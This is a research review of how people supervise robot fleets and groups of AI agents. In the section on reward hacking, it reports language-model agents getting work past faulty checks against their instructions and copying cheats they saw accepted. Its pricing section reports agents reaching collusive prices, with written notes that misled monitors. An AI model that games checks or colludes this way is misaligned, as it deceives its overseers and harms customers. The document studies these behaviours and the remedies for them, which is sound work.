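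Measured fan-out can be much lower than these estimates. In an experiment reported in *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot on a simulated search and rescue task while solving puzzles. Fan-out was 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that could not. By the formula, they spent about 43 per cent of their time on a single robot when it could plan and 60 per cent when it could not.

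People may also check a robot more often than it needs. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because "neglect time" confuses how long the robot can cope alone with how long the person chooses to leave it alone. In three experiments, a model that separated these quantities predicted people's fan-out more accurately. If delivery robots can each manage alone for two minutes and each visit takes 30 seconds, the simple formula gives a fan-out of five. If the supervisor returns to each robot after one minute instead, fan-out drops to three. Supervisors would probably check more often on another company's robots, whose limits they don't know, so a fan-out measured on a familiar fleet is likely to be too high for a mixed one.

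### Noticing and predicting what a group will do

Fan-out accounts for the time people spend helping robots but mostly leaves out the work of noticing that something is wrong. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied that work with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and afterwards the participant reported its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7. In one study, 16 people saw 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two from clip to clip. In another, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

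Hunt and colleagues compared people's accuracy and workload ratings for the same number of drones after a smaller, equal or larger group. Changes of two had little effect on accuracy, but people tended to rate a given number as less demanding after a smaller group and more demanding after a larger one, as if some of the earlier strain remained. With changes of eight or more, this pattern in the workload ratings disappeared, and increases began to reduce accuracy. People identified the missing drone less often after an increase of eight than when the number had stayed the same, and more often after a decrease of eight.

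These effects were modest, and the paper reports averages with standard errors but no significance tests. The task was also artificial. Software could flag a missing drone, as the paper points out, and real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Hunt and colleagues advise adding robots a few at a time where possible, which an operator with one fleet can do. On a shared street, the number of machines in view depends on other companies' dispatchers, so someone supervising several companies' machines might face large jumps in that number without being able to control them.

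A supervisor who notices a change may still not know what the group will do next. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) write that people working with a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate through simple local rules, need both to understand its present state and to predict the effect of a command. Participants had to choose when to tell a swarm that was forming one shape to form another. They learned to give the command close to the best moment, and displays that showed the robots' level of agreement could improve their performance. That agreement is hard to see on an ordinary map because it is a property of the whole group, which no single icon shows.

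It is less clear how a display should present the software's own uncertainty. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people and swarms in emergencies, argues that control depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, and whether they can contest and override the machine, but it lists how to present confidence scores as an open research question. Combining several owners' data in one display would add another problem, because one company's "90 per cent sure" may not mean the same as another's.

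### When stepping in too early makes things worse

Fan-out models generally assume that a robot does worse the longer a person neglects it, which implies that the supervisor should return to it as soon as possible. A swarm, however, can do better if the supervisor waits, because it needs time to settle after a command and a second command that comes too soon disturbs it. Researchers call this advantage of waiting *neglect benevolence*.

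*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 21 people steered a swarm of 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together. When a participant gave a heading, each robot misread it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. In a group of 16 robots that can all sense one another, averaging would reduce a typical error of 40 degrees to about 10. A new heading brought back the original errors, and the averaging had to start again.

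Each participant worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture took ten seconds to come back. The third had the same delays, but the display also predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Heading commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
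| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity is a mathematical measure of how well the robots hold together as one network. With a delay, people gave about a third fewer commands and the swarm held together better, which Walker and colleagues take as support for neglect benevolence. However, people found fewer targets with the delay alone, because they were also steering by outdated information. Better connectivity therefore does not necessarily mean better performance. The predictive display recovered most of the lost performance, and results with it did not differ significantly from those without delay, although a small difference could easily go undetected with 21 participants. The researchers did not ask some participants to wait and others to hurry, so the evidence that waiting helps is indirect.

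A simple calculation shows that waiting before giving an order can save time, but only up to a point. Suppose a group of robots is heading for a shelf 10 metres away, and its speed in metres per minute always equals the remaining distance to its target in metres. The supervisor wants the group to go instead to a point 5 metres along the path. If the supervisor gives the order at once, the robots slow down immediately and take 3.9 minutes to get within 10 centimetres of the point. If the supervisor lets them continue towards the shelf and gives the order as they pass the point, they get there in 0.7 minutes, assuming they can stop at once. If the supervisor waits until they have travelled 9 metres, they have to come back, and the total is 6 minutes.

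Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment. They recommended automated aids because people have limited ability to estimate that moment. Such an aid needs to know the robots' rules of motion. When those are unavailable, rougher cues might be enough. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating whether a swarm is ready from the time since the last command, the accuracy of its heading and how well it is holding together. An outside observer could see some of these cues without the owner's source code.

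A supervisor has a related reason to wait when the coin-tossing robots are blocked in the corridor, because only one block in eight lasts more than three rounds. Waiting achieves nothing if the robots always switch, so the supervisor has to know which kind is in the corridor.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest field trials of one person supervising many robots came from OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's final exercise, held at an army urban training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes emphatically that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

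The swarm consisted of small ground robots and drones, which had to search buildings and respond to tagged objects standing in for hostile people, explosives and targets. A *swarm commander*, out of sight of the vehicles, viewed a three-dimensional model of the site in a virtual-reality headset. The commander mostly started parts of a prepared plan or chose a *tactic*, such as surveying a building, and did not steer individual vehicles. Software could then pick suitable vehicles and let them find their own routes. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the trial, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments to it.

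Two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system since 2017, took turns. Over twelve shifts, Adams and colleagues used a chest sensor, a microphone and a noise meter to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. A score of 60 or more meant overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) were in overload, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's estimates.

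Some periods were harder than the average. On 16 November, visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift with 91 real vehicles, and the team wanted as many of them moving as possible. The commander was in overload for 16 per cent of that period and for about 5 per cent of the rest of the shift, when the team added 30 simulated vehicles. Launching so many vehicles from a small area left many blocked at once, so their requests were not independent. Vehicles normally tried to clear such blocks themselves, and the commander would usually let them. With visitors watching, social pressure led the commander to step in before the vehicles had the time they needed, and the extra commands contributed to the overload. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) examines how to launch larger swarms from such a confined area.

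The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when almost nothing was flying. The radio network kept failing, the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue commands that did not go through. Both commanders also reported a heavy workload when they could not rely on the software to assign vehicles and had to pick them one by one. A limit based only on the number of robots would not account for these causes.

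The evidence that one person can command such a swarm is good, though narrower than the paper's title suggests. The commanders were experts in their own system, and other team members changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the communications. The trial did not compare one commander with a larger crew on the same mission. The workload estimates may also have been too low or too high. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using averages from a model of someone supervising a single drone. This could have missed overload in a commander struggling with a cluttered display. Stress probably raised some estimates through its effect on heart rate. In the interview, Adams called the results a first step and "not a final solution". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a separate system, by other OFFSET developers, intended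 to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

Perkins found that group commands are necessary for supervising large numbers of robots but make it harder for the person to observe and direct each one. This may be acceptable when the robots are interchangeable, as many of the OFFSET drones were, but it is more serious when one robot in the group belongs to another company and follows a different rule for giving way.

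### Losing the picture, trusting too much and losing practice

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The OFFSET commanders lost it when position reports fell half a minute or more behind. One recalled that they kept assigning tasks while knowing that the system did not have accurate vehicle positions: "We were flying blind." A supervisor with a smooth but outdated display might not realise that the positions are wrong.

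Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe a cycle in which people who seldom have to act can lose skill, become less sensitive to warning signs and grow complacent. When something goes wrong, they respond late or badly, and their organisation may conclude that it needs more automation, which leaves them with even less to do. One of their examples is the US Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. A US Army investigation found that procedures for autonomous operation were unclear and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. The paper reviews accidents and earlier literature. It makes the cycle plausible but does not measure how fast skill declines or how often better-practised operators would have caught an error.

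The same review describes over-reliance as a consequence of good performance. The longer a system has worked well, the more readily people accept its output, even against their own experienced judgement. Suppose a monitoring program reports "no conflict" correctly 9,999 times in 10,000. A supervisor who agrees without looking will be right just as often, so there will be almost no sign in daily work that the supervisor has stopped checking. A manager would have to insert test cases to find out.

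Quiet work is also difficult because, as Cummings (2014) notes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, people find it very hard to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes. OFFSET shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours, but they were busy, and none of the 12,181 workload estimates was low enough to count as underload. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a supervisor who watches a city's robots all night while little goes wrong. That supervisor may have trouble with self-control, in the sense used by Sterz and colleagues, long before running out of time to attend to the robots.

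Cummings also distinguishes knowledge from expertise. In her view, people gain expertise only by using their knowledge under widely different and uncertain conditions. A pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. By this standard, years of supervising a reliable fleet would be poor preparation for a conflict between two fleets. Simulated conflicts could provide some of the missing practice if they include machines that follow unfamiliar rules.

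### Two organisations on one training site

In nearly all these experiments, the robots had one owner and followed a single set of rules, and people could use whatever data the system had. Many participants had training, and the OFFSET commanders had a great deal. Adding a second supervisor does not by itself change these conditions. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), two people supervised eight robots that were building a simple structure. In one condition, each person had a separate region and a fixed way of giving commands, and in the other, both could use all the app's features. They shared an app, a task and a fleet, so neither had to find out what a stranger's robots would do or ask another organisation to stop a robot.

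The OFFSET trials came closer to that situation in their last days. DARPA unexpectedly announced that two separately developed swarms would work on the training site together: the one Adams and colleagues were studying and another from a team led by Northrop Grumman. In the final joint shift, the first team had 140 real vehicles in its launch area and the second had 181. Each team stayed in its own half of the site and had no direct communication with the other. The first team's commanders could see the positions of the other team's vehicles, but not their tasks or capabilities, and the battery icons showed only full or empty.

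The arrangement worked mostly because the commanders had little need to deal with the other swarm. One said afterwards that they had "largely ignored" the other team, and the second commander found it easy to keep the swarms apart by area. Estimated workload was generally moderate, but this is weak evidence that sharing a site is easy, because the commanders had only 31 and 27 vehicles of their own in the first two joint shifts, and two commanders shared the work in the last. The other team's position reports also slowed down the display.

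Adams and colleagues expect that workload would have been higher if the two swarms had mixed, because a commander would have had to tell the vehicles apart. A similar difficulty arose within one team during the final shift, when two commanders divided their half of the site between them and could talk across the room. One said this lowered the workload because they trusted the other to speak up near the boundary. The other found the workload higher, partly because they had to work out whether their own commands or their colleague's had caused something near the boundary. Neither had to settle such a question with the Northrop Grumman team, which they could not call directly.

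## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The two OFFSET swarms shared a site for only three shifts, too few to learn how often such pairings go wrong. Software agents are much easier to bring together. Researchers can run thousands of them, restart a group from the same position and change one feature at a time, so they can produce emergent behaviour on purpose and measure it. Most of the agents in these experiments are language models that receive written instructions and some record of earlier rounds. No human supervised the agents, so the experiments can show what a supervisor would have to look for, but not whether a person would find it in time.

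### Conventions that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents develop shared habits without central direction. Each population had 24 agents running the same language model. The software repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. Populations of all four models tested still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the models.

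The letters had no meaning, so each should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others. When fresh agents running one of the models chose between Q and M, they were neutral, picking M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials. By the third encounter, agents picked M 56 per cent of the time. This preference arose because the model treated the two letters differently when responding to its history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. Testing a fresh agent cannot detect this difference, because a fresh agent has no history.

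One agent's log would have shown it repeating letters that had worked and dropping letters that had failed. The bias became visible only when the researchers ran many populations, usually 40 for each model, and counted which letter won, whereas a supervisor of a real system normally gets one run. Critics have called it trivial that an agent repeats a successful word. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this criticism overlooks the collective bias, which appeared even when individual agents had none.

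Group size also affects the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how four models respond to each possible history and used those responses to simulate much larger populations. With one model, individual agents preferred one word of a pair but groups of six or more favoured the other, so a trial with five agents would have been misleading about larger groups. The result became fully predictable above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words. Populations of models with nearly identical individual preferences could also settle on different words. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations running two of the models settled on "her" and those running the other two settled on "his".

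Each of these populations used a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed three models in each population of 24 agents, and each model began with its own meaningless label. In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models from a family competed, the larger one won between 67 and 83 per cent of the trials. Three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25 per cent, which is not a clear difference. Tracking each label's share of the population round by round showed the weaker models' agents moving towards the stronger model's label. A single agent's log would have shown only the labels that agent heard and used.

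### Groups that stay tipped

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions. Once a whole population had agreed on a letter, they added agents that always used the other one. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. The lowest threshold, 2 per cent, was a single agent in a population of 48. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) compares this range with the 25 per cent measured in human groups, and notes that in all these studies every participant could meet every other. Machines in a city mostly meet their neighbours, so the thresholds may not apply to them.

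Removing the agents that caused a change may not undo it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents that could each back one of two opinions, A or B. At each step one agent, with no memory of earlier steps, learned what all the others backed and then declared its own choice. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing A closely followed

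P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m is the share backing A minus the share backing B, β is the strength of the majority's influence, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks A 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group backs B, m is −0.9 and the agent picks A only 4 per cent of the time, so the group stays with B even though every agent leans towards A. If h is instead 0.4, which means an agent picks A 83 per cent of the time in an evenly split group, the group returns to A. For β = 2, this happens when h is above about 0.27, or a 74 per cent preference. With one of the models, a group can get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs.

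In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always backed the less favoured opinion, waited for the group to switch to it, and then removed them. The group did not switch back. On another topic, where the model's own leaning was stronger, the group recovered even after the researchers added and removed 225 such agents. A supervisor reading the individual logs would have seen agents agreeing with a large majority, but not where the majority came from, because the remaining agents had no memory of the ones that had left. The change was visible in the overall balance of opinion, m, but to recognise that the group was trapped, the supervisor would also have needed to know what the same agents would do from an even start. To flip such a group, the researchers had to add enough stubborn agents on the opposite side. A supervisor who takes a faulty agent out of service should therefore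 check whether the others still behave as it did.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty automatic check. An honest agent could fail the check or report it. An agent cheated if it got its work past the check in a way its instructions forbade.

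Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record included a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In the first round of the team experiments, 33 per cent of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that work would be accepted if it passed the visible checks. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was removed.

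Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but they stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance acts as permission, and also because the example itself supplies a method. A rejected example still supplies the method, so removing it from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

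To track how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of this cheating was probably not copied, because in a separate test 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing only honest, failed work from six teammates.

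Agents shown an accepted cheat often gave its acceptance as their reason for copying it, so a reader could learn from a single log why one agent had cheated, but not how many others had. In the first round after the planted cheat, someone who opened one agent's log at random would have had an 89 per cent chance of finding an honest agent. The share of cheats in each round, split by what each agent's neighbours had done, showed how cheating grew and how it spread between agents.

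Several interventions reduced the spread. The figures below all come from the same OpenAI model but from separate experiments, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Intervention | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96 per cent | 68 per cent |
| One honest agent's warning in the team chat | 64 per cent | 21 per cent |
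| Two honest agents' warnings in the team chat | 76 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Warnings from the honest agents in the networks, after three rounds | 30 per cent | 12 per cent |

Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. In that case 82 per cent of warned agents cheated, against 20 per cent when the record had not labelled the cheat. Vaid therefore advises warning the team before the system accepts any work, and accepting work only after it has passed hidden checks. Handing over to a new agent also helped. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

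Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites a study in which a different Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Each network contained only one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are strong evidence that agents of this kind copy one another, but they do not show how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary use.

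### Pricing agents from different developers

Pricing agents can harm the public without breaking any instruction. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts two studies. Calvano and others showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can reach prices above the competitive level. Fish and others later put language models in a similar market, and these also reached high prices, though nobody had instructed them to coordinate. In both studies, all the sellers ran the same program.

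*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from four developers. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds. They could not communicate, and they knew only their costs, the price limits, and recent prices and results. Their instructions asked them to maximise long-run profit and mentioned neither coordination nor competitors' strategies. With a cost of 1.00, the competitive price was 1.33, and a single owner of all four firms would have charged 2.05. Each seller would earn about 0.08 per round if all charged 1.33 and about 0.20 if all charged 2.05. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and cut the others' profits to 0.08 each.

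Lee's profit index is (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit). It is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. An average profit of 0.14, for example, gives an index of about one half. Lee ran each combination of sellers 20 times and measured the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
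| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | None |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

An owner who tested a DeepSeek agent against copies of itself would have expected fairly competitive prices, but the index was three times as high when two of the sellers were Gemini agents. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, then lowered its price for about 30 rounds and mostly held it steady after that. The DeepSeek sellers priced slightly below Gemini and earned more, so an investigator who looked for the firm with the largest gain would have missed the one that kept prices high. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison,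 because most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lee also used only one prompt and each developer's cheapest model.

Each agent also wrote short notes on its plans and what it had learned. A supervisor could have read these notes, but they were a poor guide to the state of the market. DeepSeek agents described the price they settled on as tacit collusion even in the half of their runs that ended near the competitive level. The GPT agents almost never mentioned collusion or cooperation, yet customers in their market paid more than a monopolist would have charged. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and likewise concluded that monitoring an agent's written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

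The population measures also had a weakness. The GPT market looks competitive if judged by profit alone, because its prices were so high that customers stayed away and the sellers earned little. Lee had to combine profit with the average price to distinguish this market from a competitive one. A supervisor who relies on one figure for the whole population could misjudge it in the same way.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested remedies in a different market, in which two firms chose quantities of several goods. Without a remedy, the firms colluded severely in half of the runs, mainly by dividing the goods between them. Adding a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. The researchers then added an outside program that checked public market results for signs of coordination and applied penalties from a published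 list. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs, with 90 runs in each condition. The program did not rewrite the agents' decisions or need their private notes. That would be useful to an authority overseeing several owners, although the program did need the power to penalise every firm in the market.

### Detecting a drift and correcting it

A supervisor with a population measure must still decide when a change is large enough to act on. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems) proposes a system that watches for such changes, estimates which agents caused them and intervenes (Alqithami, 2025). Possible measures include inequality between the agents' rewards, how closely two agents' actions move together, and the load on a shared resource. The agents were small learning programs, not language models, in simulated games such as sharing a limited resource.

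The detector adds up small excesses over time. At each step it computes

S = max(0, previous S + current value − normal value − allowance),

and it raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Suppose a hospital normally has ten long robot blocks a day, and its supervisor sets an allowance of two and a threshold of 20. If the daily number rises to 15, any one day still looks unremarkable, but S grows by three a day and the alarm comes on the seventh day. Alqithami's version also adjusts the threshold automatically to limit false alarms. After an alarm, the system traces chains of influence between recorded events and ranks the agents by their contribution. It can then penalise the agents at the top of the list, override part of their decision-making ("patching") or restrict communication between them.

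Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations. When some agents began breaking the rules partway through a 2,000-step episode, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps. With a tenth of the agents misbehaving, the agent ranked first was a real culprit in 97 per cent of the cases where the system produced a ranking. The system reduced rule-breaking in 96 per cent of the settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9 per cent. In one test with 100 agents, the rate of rule-breaking fell from 71 to 63 per cent. With 500 agents and no planted culprits, the reduction was 1.5 per cent.

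Testing the parts separately gave the most useful result for designing a supervisory role. Detection without intervention and penalties without patching each left rule-breaking almost unchanged. Patching the responsible agents produced nearly all the benefit. A fixed cap on what an agent could take eliminated rule-breaking, which suggests that a simple limit is better whenever the designers know in advance what to forbid. The log of an individual agent would have shown it asking for a large share because that brought a high reward. The design includes a dashboard that calls in a human operator after repeated alarms, but the simulations did not test how a person would use it.

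### From software to streets and ports

The pricing results apply most directly to real markets, because real sellers already use pricing software. Lee notes that margins at German petrol stations rose only after both stations in a local pair had adopted such software. This fits the laboratory finding that the result depends on the combination of sellers.

Field evidence for the spread of cheating is weaker. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. The strength of the effect is unclear, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling which agents saw a cheat.

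Physical machines have fewer ways to copy one another. A delivery robot with fixed rules cannot copy a behaviour from a robotaxi's record. A behaviour could still spread between owners if a company trained new software on recordings of other companies' vehicles, but this would probably take months rather than a few rounds. A port whose cranes and vehicles plan from a shared log of completed jobs is closer to Vaid's set-up, because a shortcut logged as successful could influence every system that uses the log.

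*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of humans and pairs of AI agents developed shared ways of describing things, but mixed pairs consistently failed to. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that mixed groups do not change steadily as the share of agents rises. A trial with a few robots among many pedestrians may therefore be a poor guide to a street with many robots. Lee and Minegishi and colleagues varied the model but not the language or culture in which the agents worked, so their results provide little evidence about cultural mismatch.

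Intervening is also riskier outside a simulation. Researchers can override a simulated agent and start again if the result is bad, but a sudden override in the physical world could leave a loaded crane or a moving car in a dangerous position. Alqithami warns that physical systems may need their own rules and limits on how fast anyone intervenes. A city also cannot be restarted 40 times, so its supervisor would have to compare districts or weeks, which differ in many other ways. The supervisor would first need data from every owner to close the population-scale monitoring gap.

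The remedies that worked in these experiments require different amounts of authority. Patching requires access to another owner's software, and penalties require power over every participant. Reversing an acceptance requires control of a shared record. A warning needs only a channel that the other participants read, which the two OFFSET teams did not have. Vaid's results suggest that warnings would have to go out before a site operator or regulator has approved the behaviour.

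## Robotaxi fleets in daily operation

Robotaxi companies run thousands of driverless cars on public streets and keep staff on duty to help them. Regulators, a senator's inquiry and several embarrassing failures have revealed more about this work than about any comparable job. Most of the evidence concerns one company's cars at a time. Those cars can still block each other, so the evidence shows how hard joint behaviour is to manage even when one company has authority over every vehicle involved.

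### How a Waymo car gets help

The companies disagree about what the job resembles. Writing for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens it to the work of a dispatcher who advises human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole journey. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey describe the steps:

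1. The car's software meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed. Other requests are simple checks on whether the cabin is empty or clean.
2. A program matches the request with a free assistant who holds a certificate for that type of request.
3. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video.
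4. The assistant answers the question, for example by confirming which lane the cones close. In harder cases the assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.
5. The software compares the advice with the current scene and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
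6. The assistant goes back to a general pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

An answer normally arrives within seconds, and Waymo says that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies.

The assistants can't drive a stopped car away. Often the car resumes by itself. If it has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a member of Waymo's Event Response Team, its most senior assistants, can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training. Otherwise a roadside crew, police officer or firefighter has to drive the car. An officer who is already beside the car can move it quickly. According to Axios, the officer who moved a Waymo out of an ambulance's way in Austin needed about 30 seconds to get in, and then nearly a minute, in contact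 with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, but the ratio is not a fan-out, because no assistant has a fixed set of cars and some of the fleet is always parked. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars. About half of the assistants work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, while the Event Response Team is entirely in the United States. Waymo plans its staffing from the usual number of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage, which works on an ordinary day. It expects requests per mile to keep falling.

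### Seven companies compared

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, compares the replies. The delay in the table is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the remote assistant.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Licence and other requirements |
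|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | US licence, experience of remote operations |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | US licence, except for a few staff whose disability prevents it; about 60 days' training |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | US licence, clean record |
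| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | US licence held for three years, clean record |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad | US or Philippine licence, five years' clean record, tests of colour vision and spatial recognition |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | US licence, driving record check, computer and communication skills |

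Markey's office treats the longer delays as a hazard and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. A quarter-second delay is probably tolerable when an assistant only advises a stationary car, and the wait for a free assistant can be hundreds of times longer. The delay matters more at Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive a car remotely. They may do so only as a last resort, starting from a standstill, at up to 10 mph.

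Waymo's staff in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence and speak good English, and they receive training in the road rules of the places where the cars drive. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test. Its report gives no error rates for staff with either kind of licence, so it can't show whether the difference affects safety.

A school bus incident provides better evidence against the companies' assurance that their software will ignore bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car's sensors can show that a proposed path is blocked, but the software has less basis for rejecting a wrong answer about something it could not determine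 with confidence.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, the figure an outsider would most need to judge whether they have enough staff. Motional gave only a breakdown by type. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

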